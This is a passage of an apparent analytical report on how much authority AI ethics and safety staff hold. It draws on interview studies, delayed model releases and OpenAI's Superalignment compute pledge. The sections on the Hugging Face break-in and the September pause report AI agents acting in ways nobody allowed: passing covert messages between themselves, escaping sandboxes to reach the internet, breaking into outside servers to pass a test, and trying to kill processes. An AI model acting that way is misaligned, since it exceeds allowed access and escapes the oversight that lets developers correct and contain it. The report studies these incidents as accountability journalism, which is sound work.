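If the product manager is willing to listen, ethics staff still need evidence. Product teams work toward a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and expect objections to include numbers too. An intern called James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw anyone produce such proof while he was there. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness between groups of users asked whether they had to score 80 percent or 85, but often there was no legal standard or agreed answer.

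The demand for numbers favors the launch, though it is reasonable up to a point, since a company can't act on every worry an employee raises. A new feature's effect on clicks shows up within weeks, while a harm that ethics staff prevented doesn't show up anywhere. Companies may also lack the data to measure bias. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did not know their users' race or other characteristics and had to use substitutes such as language or zip code. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a possible harm was realistic, which left them free to dismiss it.

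### Which arguments work

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said the most effective argument for changing a product is that the law requires it. One said that a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The researchers did not set out to recruit legal or policy staff, so this is an outside view of lawyers' power, from people who would have liked such power themselves.

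Arguments about product quality also work. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Others, in Rakova and colleagues' study, appealed to the fear of bad publicity by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

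After a scandal breaks, ethics staff briefly get much more control, and some of the work they do during that time lasts. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that a method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content, built for tense periods such as elections, had led to a broader project.

Arguments that a product is morally wrong, or that it harms a small number of people, mostly fail. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team resisted because local content was too small a share of the total to affect its main targets. A manager who worked on fairness said that when such work would badly hurt the product and there is no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

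Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics work survives where it also serves legal compliance, product quality or crisis control. They call this "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product" that software companies often launch, which is the most basic version people can use. Much ethics work serves one of these purposes, including work on discrimination in advertising and on chatbots that make things up. But having to serve them can also change what the staff work on. One interviewee's team worked on explaining the company's systems to users until the company moved the team to legal compliance.

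It can also lead to bad fixes, such as blocking any output that mentions certain identities. This can reduce the company's own risk, but one interviewee pointed out that it erases the people who have those identities.

### What happens at the deadline

Many product teams consult ethics staff only near the end of development, when a model is already trained and a major change would delay the launch. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in for an important release learned that the product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

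The usual result is a compromise. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a case in which ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because they expected misuse. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it saw as a selling point, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. Another company hurriedly added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. Staff at several companies said they had known beforehand about some of the faults that made the news after a generative AI launch.

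Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of people who audit algorithms reported having made recommendations that companies did not implement. The figure counts anyone with at least one such recommendation, so an auditor who made 50 and saw 49 adopted would be included. It doesn't measure the share of recommendations that companies ignored. Safety inspectors in most industries would probably report similar experiences.

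Some ethics staff do not want to make the final decision. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to supply accurate information and that they knew too little about a product to judge every trade-off. The applied scientist with three months was frustrated by how product teams compromised, but still said that leaving decisions to product managers was "the right way for it to be done". By contrast, when Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, several of the 13 groups recommended an absolute veto over AI systems. The participants had a particular interest in responsible AI, and they were designing an imaginary company, so they would not face the consequences of a veto.

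A team that has learned to persuade its colleagues can still lose its influence in a reorganization. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Constant reorganization is a nuisance for engineers too, but it hurts ethics staff more because much of their influence depends on knowing whom to ask and being trusted by that person, and they may have to build those relationships again with new people.

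### The risk to people who object

Someone who delays a launch may get a worse performance review. Companies judge staff largely by how much they contribute to the company's main targets, and preventing harm rarely counts. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes risking their careers, had found possible bias in a model that was about to be deployed.

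Dave, who started the AI ethics work at one company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because, if a problem appeared around a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He also thought that companies pressured people who were "often not senior enough to be making those decisions" to tell teams to stop a launch. A formal right to stop a launch would help with this, because the person using it would be doing an assigned job instead of starting a conflict.

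The risk is lower for senior people. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said others listened to their concerns because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the team to discuss them.

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that staff from marginalized groups carried more of the risk. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said that people who have experienced discrimination are often the most committed to the work, so they speak up more often. She felt she had to speak whenever she thought something terrible was happening anywhere in the company. Some of the pushback was openly hostile, and she felt she had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out in 2020, as a warning.

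That explanation is plausible, and the people who described the risk had little to gain by inventing it. But Ali and colleagues had no figures comparing promotions or dismissals between groups, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Ethics staff can also lose their jobs without having objected to anything. Several participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study lost their jobs before the research began or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a colleague was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

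### Signs of change

These four studies are now at least two years old, and companies have changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies often describe staff who found bias by accident or looked for it only after a scandal. More recent ones describe regular fairness tests, specialist jobs and mandatory checklists, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets.

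The review's best evidence of change comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and heard that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A different choice of interviewees can't explain the shift.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies, spread throughout the period, also report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The count indicates how common the problem is, but not how severe. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which might incline them to see progress, though this finding is unfavorable to the industry. The two trends are compatible because a company can hire specialists and require more paperwork while still letting the product manager decide the launch date.

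Researchers have seldom been able to watch ethics staff try to influence products. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is a partial exception, based on about 22 hours of meetings and conversations at one company that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The title reflects the attitude of staff who thought the procedures did not apply to them.

Much less of this research covers staff who work on catastrophic risk. Deng and colleagues included "safety" and "red teaming" among their search terms, but the tasks researchers had studied most were fairness testing, explaining models' outputs and documentation. The closest recent work is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), whose interviews in August and September 2025 included at least seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies.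 Some questions were about how companies decide to deploy AI systems, but the study was mainly about AI that does AI research and was not designed to measure safety staff's influence.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on the worries of workers at leading AI companies. The report's co-author called the level of concern "difficult to overstate". This doesn't show what happened when employees raised their concerns, which the public still learns mostly from individual accounts such as David Robinson's.

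Interviews may also miss some of the staff's successes. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, and many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. Companies' own records would be better evidence. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that ethics teams track how often a product change exceeds a set limit on bias and is approved anyway. A company could publish that count without naming the products.

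## Releases that were delayed or changed on safety grounds

When a company holds back a finished model and cites safety, outsiders get a rare chance to see whether its safety staff can change a decision. Most cases are ambiguous because companies also delay products when they lack chips, have features to finish or fear bad press, and they seldom say who decided.

### Early cases, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a passable news article, but published only a small version, saying it feared people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. Its policy staff, under Jack Clark, helped plan a staged release, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Policy researchers published the reasoning behind the schedule, which is fairly good evidence that they influenced it. Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the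 danger for publicity, and the announcement did attract a lot of it. In August two computer scientists released their own copy of the full-size model, so a version was publicly available during the last few months that OpenAI withheld its own.

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but executives let the public try LaMDA only in a small test in 2022. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had told the chatbot's developers it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a business reason for caution, because a chatbot that made things up could damage the reputation of its search engine.

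Google became less cautious after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It sped up its reviews and opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI ethics reviews, overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch. Evidently, nobody working on safety could hold Google to its earlier standard once a competitor had a popular product.

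Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released a version to the public about a year later. It said it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable AI. Many of its founders were safety researchers, so there was little distinction between safety staff and executives. A small company with no sales operation would have needed some of that time anyway. But Anthropic probably gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT, a larger sacrifice than most such delays involved.

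OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested it, and OpenAI trained it to refuse some dangerous requests that an early version had answered, including questions about making hazardous chemicals. The testing clearly changed the product, but it may not have delayed the release, because OpenAI was also turning GPT-4 into something it could sell. Microsoft had already put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, five weeks before the official release.

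### Tests and restrictions in 2025 and early 2026

In February 2025, Anthropic held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days after a specific test result on biological weapons. Three months later, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone making such a weapon. It released the model without announcing a delay, but added stricter safeguards, including filters that block detailed weapons advice and tighter security against theft of the model. Under company policy, the testers' uncertainty was enough to trigger these safeguards, without proof that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic had some control over how demanding the policy was, and earlier that month it had narrowed the required security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

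That summer OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In June Altman postponed it because researchers had made an unexpected advance. On July 11 he postponed it again for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. It came out 25 days later. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High level. Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted time to catch up, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open model on the day of the second postponement. But OpenAI could more plausibly finish testing a model in 25 days than overhaul one.

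In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexual "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Employees, advisers and investors had objected, and one adviser warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). OpenAI was also trying to concentrate on its core products. Ethics staff have similarly told interviewers that an objection works best when it also suits the business.

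Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organizations, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it released a safer version, which its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had published evidence of the model's hacking ability, so safety staff provided at least the reasons for the restriction. Limiting an expensive model to a few customers also saves computing power, and exclusivity may have impressed other buyers.

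### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 involved a model built to work on its own for long periods. When a few employees used it, it failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company cut off access and used what it had learned to write new tests. IT Brief New Zealand describes a session in which the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, though the command timed out. OpenAI later restored limited access with more controls.

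OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day its investigators connected a much worse failure to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the technical history. In May, research models in training found flaws in an internal service for installing software. They used the flaws to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but when the service broke down in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know that models had been leaving one another messages. Security staff repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed.

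Within days, agents stuck on a very hard test rebuilt the message board. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for a way to pass the test. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin halting the tests, nearly eight weeks after employees first noticed something wrong.

Employees noticed the behavior in May, but their warning did not reach the people who needed it. It is unclear whether those employees had the power to stop the behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signs. It also found that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

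OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and later resumed this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI disclosed this second pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

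### The August slowdown

By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On the night of August 6, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

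On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, but judged its safeguards good enough for release and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI didn't give its original planned launch date for Astra in any of the three posts, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

The speed of the first announcement is good evidence that alarming test results reached the company's leaders within hours or days, but it does not show that the testers could have insisted on a pause. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, which came shortly after the disputed reorganization of the Preparedness team.

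OpenAI's own framework, which Californian law requires it to follow, also limited its choices, because a Critical rating meant halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued under the new security rules, and OpenAI could defend this by arguing that it had now specified those safeguards. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face agents might already have crossed the company's red lines. If they had, the requirement to halt development should have applied before anyone assessed Astra.

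Other pressures could explain part of the slowdown. Lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have quit without a pause. If he is right, safety staff influenced the decision because they were hard to replace, not because they had any formal authority over it.

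OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, which suggests that the slowdown was not only for show. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post that day listed the incident as one of two developments behind the changes.

Anthropic's models had also entered other organizations' systems, but a few days before OpenAI's announcement the company said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies' decisions don't clearly show whose safety staff had more influence, since a company might continue because its safeguards are better or because it ignores its safety staff.

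OpenAI's new procedures gave staff more authority during training. For the most serious alerts, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The advisers who review a launch do not have this authority. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but did not say who that would be.

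### The pause in September

On September 20 an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions again. It was restricted to a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An emergency shutdown also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

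OpenAI says it paused training of its latest models from September 20 to October 1. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the wider halt began only hours after the company disclosed on September 25 that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. Most of the affected work may therefore have stopped for only about six days.

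The timing suggests that political embarrassment played a part. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown, so carrying on as usual would have looked odd. President Trump, however, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI gave an unusually specific reason. In its safety case, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in those controls. Writing down such assumptions could strengthen safety staff's position, because they can then ask for a halt by showing that an assumption is false, without having to predict a disaster.

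The pause led OpenAI to make a lasting change in October, when it ended internet access for frontier training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company also had its strongest models attack the new containment. They found novel routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

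### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. Leaders had set the launch date, and staff received invitations to the launch party before the testing began.

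OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it recognized the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the week was long enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI describes a much longer period of testing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where it says that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. This account and the Post's could both be true, because the outside testers worked on successive versions during development, while the disputed week concerned a particular set of tests for catastrophic risk.

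The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published in August 2024, rated the model's persuasiveness as borderline medium risk, and the company's framework at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. OpenAI's rules therefore probably would not have blocked the model even without the rush. But if the later analysis had found a more serious risk, the public would already have been using the model.

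In June 2024 OpenAI also postponed GPT-4o's new voice mode by about a month, partly to make it better at refusing certain content and partly to prepare enough servers.

Short testing periods may since have become more common. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had months with GPT-4 were now getting days with newer models. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

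### The main cases compared

| Case | What changed, and for how long | Who decided | Sign of safety staff's influence | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full model held back nine months | OpenAI's leaders | Policy staff helped plan the stages | Publicity |
| Google's chatbots, 2020–2022 | No general release for about three years | Executives | Executives cited safety standards | Risk to search business |
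| First Claude, 2022 | Held back about a year | Founders | Founders were often safety researchers | Small company, no sales operation |
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | About seven months from training to release | OpenAI's leaders | Testers' findings changed its answers | Product work |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Held back ten days | Chief executive and scaling officer, under company policy | A specific test result | None reported |
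| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stricter safeguards, no announced delay | Chief executive and scaling officer, under company policy | Tests could not rule out danger | Reputation |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Second delay of 25 days | Altman announced it | Advisory group reviewed tests | Competition |
| ChatGPT adult mode, 2026 | Shelved indefinitely | Not disclosed | Staff and advisers objected | Investors' objections, focus on core products |
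| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Selected users only for about two months | Not disclosed | Red team showed its hacking ability | Computing costs, marketing |
| OpenAI training after Hugging Face, 2026 | Some reinforcement learning paused for two weeks | Not disclosed | Security alert exposed the attack | Public and political pressure |
| Astra, 2026 | Parts of development and release slowed; length of launch delay unknown | Not disclosed | Tests triggered a written rule | Law, share sale, departures |
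| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training and evaluation paused for up to 11 days | Not disclosed | A safety assumption failed | Incidents on government websites |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Launched on schedule after about a week of tests for catastrophic risk | Leaders set the date | Staff complaints did not move it | Google's conference |

### Which delays become public

Of the 13 cases in the table, 12 are delays, restrictions or added safeguards, and only one is a launch that went ahead after rushed tests. This imbalance reflects how the information becomes public, since a company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible. After OpenAI disclosed its pause of the long-running model, Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, praised it for pausing and for describing the problem in detail. OpenAI has told policymakers that it will work on international approaches to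 deciding when development "should slow or stop".

Companies have no similar reason to announce that they refused their safety staff's request for more time. The public learned about GPT-4o's week of tests and the dispute over Bard because people talked to reporters.

Suppose that safety staff at a company object to 20 launches, and executives accept five of the objections and overrule 15. If the company announces four of the five resulting delays and one overruled objection leaks, the public will think executives accepted four out of five objections, when they actually accepted one in four. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies has the real ones.

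Companies sometimes disclose warnings they failed to act on, usually after a public failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. It then disclosed that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because other tests and users' reactions looked good. The unheeded warning of May 2026 also became public after a failure, in the report on Hugging Face. If neither episode had caused visible trouble, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the warnings.

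TechRadar reported that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company considered similar to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behavior that appears in training or testing.

Some successes of safety staff also go unreported, because when engineers fix a problem early, the company has no delay to announce. The number of announced delays is therefore a poor measure of the staff's authority. A log of every request to delay a launch, including the outcome and the name of the person who decided, would be far more useful, especially if an outside evaluator could check that it was complete.

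## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would work on getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The team mainly needed computing power, and launch dates mattered less to it than to the staff who tested GPT-4o or Astra. OpenAI publicly promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had at the time. The team lasted about ten months, and people who knew its work said it never got close to that amount.

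### Why chips were the budget that mattered

Safety researchers can do theory without chips, but they need chips to test whether an idea works on a large model, and product teams want the same chips.

In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. The team also planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to test whether its methods would detect them. These models could not be sold, so no product team would share the cost of training them.

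The chips were also worth a great deal to the rest of the company. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reported that the company's revenue had directly tracked its computing power. OpenAI took in $2 billion in 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts of capacity (AI companies often measure their data centers by the electricity they use). At that ratio, a fifth of the capacity corresponded to about $400 million in annual revenue. The estimate is crude, because some of the chips were used for research and earned nothing directly, but it suggests why executives might approve new hires for a safety team more readily than new chips.

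University groups do some good safety research cheaply on small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

### What the pledge left open

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on superintelligence alignment. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one.

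OpenAI didn't define "secured" in its pledge. The word could have meant only the chips OpenAI was running that month or also those it had ordered. OpenAI also didn't specify whose work would count toward the pledge. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute".

The promise also set no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team as saying that its members never learned whether they would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

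The amount was also fixed, while OpenAI's total capacity was growing very fast. If we assume that the total triples every year, a fifth of mid-2023 capacity would fall from 20 percent of the total to 6.7 percent after one year and 2.2 percent after two. The table also shows a faster growth rate and the "5 percent a year" reading.

| What safety research gets | Assumed growth of total | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
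|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of mid-2023 capacity | Threefold a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| A fifth of mid-2023 capacity | Fourfold a year | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| A twentieth of mid-2023 capacity | Threefold a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Threefold annual growth proved realistic. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would therefore have expected far more by 2025 than the company had promised in writing.

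The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still technically keep the promise. At the assumed threefold growth, it could give safety research no computing power for three years, then supply the full four-year amount in the fourth year with about six days of its total capacity. Alignment researchers would have lost three years of experiments.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised computing power. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded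 to Kahn's questions.

Refused requests alone are weak evidence, since most research groups probably ask for more chips than they get. But few of those groups were publicly promised computing power. OpenAI's later growth doesn't explain the shortfall, because Kahn's sources compared the team's share with the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not with its larger later total.

The sources were anonymous, and several may have been disappointed members of the team. They said they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed the company to take back shares from critics. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his standing in the company. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

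If the five are right, the team's computing budget depended heavily on one man's relationship with the chief executive. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. If the other source is right, even a co-founder in good standing couldn't get OpenAI to deliver the computing power it had promised. On either account, executives could cut the team's budget.

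According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, the team received only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Older chips do fewer calculations in the same time, so a share counted in chips would overstate the work the team could do.

How 1 to 2 percent compares with OpenAI's promise depends on what it is a percentage of. With threefold annual growth, a fifth of mid-2023 capacity would have been about 8 percent of OpenAI's total in May 2024, and a twentieth about 2 percent. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of the May 2024 total, the team got a quarter or less of what most people thought OpenAI had promised, but perhaps just enough to satisfy the "5 percent a year" reading. If it is a share of mid-2023 capacity, the team got far less than promised on either reading.

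### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. A few days before it appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had responded to Leike's public criticism of the company. They wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model" and stressed rigorous testing, but did not mention the 20 percent.

Two months later, five senators asked whether the company planned to honor its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. This was the first question in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the commitment, as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company",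 not to one team. Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day.

OpenAI has a point, because the original announcement did expect many teams to contribute. But it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment and described making current products like ChatGPT safer as a separate effort. Kwon's letter described the 20 percent as a commitment to "AI safety", which could include filtering a chatbot's answers. It also replaced the four-year term with "a multi-year period". The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a figure.

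By 2026 Altman sounded less committed to this kind of research. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk that AI destroys humanity, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may have been confused, since OpenAI had enough alignment work that year for Transluce to review its tests. But if "safety-adjacent" projects count toward the 20 percent, the company can easily meet the target.

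### What the team produced

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. If AI systems become much smarter than people, human supervisors will be like a weak teacher with a brilliant student. The researchers tested a version of this problem with existing AI models, using a small one as the teacher and a large one as the student.

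They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, inevitably with mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and perfectly taught student that the badly taught student made up:

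performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (perfectly taught student's score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the perfectly taught student gets 90 percent. A badly taught student that scores 75 percent has recovered half of the gap. If it scored 60 percent, it would have learned nothing beyond what its teacher knew.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions, even where these contradicted the weaker model's labels. This suggests that a strong model may already be able to produce the right answer and need only a rough indication of what people want.

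The results were much weaker when the models had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to real alignment training. No method worked in every setting. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and warned that their test might be too easy, because future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had less training in imitating the errors of a small model.

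The team evidently had some resources. It used a series of models up to GPT-4, which had originally taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. But adjusting an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one, and one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI also funded researchers outside the company. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships of $150,000, half of it for computing power and research costs. The grants could bring new people into the field, but they did not ease the Superalignment team's own shortage of chips.

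### The end of the team

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement in November 2023, leaving Leike to run the team. On May 14, 2024, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

Leike explained his resignation on May 17, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached "a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. More computing power would have addressed only part of his criticism, because he also wrote that "safety culture and processes have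 taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI should be doing much more on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company, and their work became part of its broader research. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report that techyes reposted, but he left OpenAI that August. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team that spring, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term AI risks had left by August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

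In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that the team had served as evidence of OpenAI's caution, and that closing it so soon was irresponsible whatever the company had learned in the meantime. He rejected the possibility that the work had become obsolete and its leaders were clinging to their jobs, because both men could easily have found equally prestigious work making AI more capable.

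Salib gave less attention to the possibility that OpenAI still took the danger seriously but preferred to address it differently. Altman and Brockman's response suggested this. As Kahn described it, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work for future ones. A company could reasonably make that choice, but a preference for practical work doesn't explain why the team had so much trouble getting chips, since its main paper was a set of experiments on existing models.

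### Comparing companies' spending on safety
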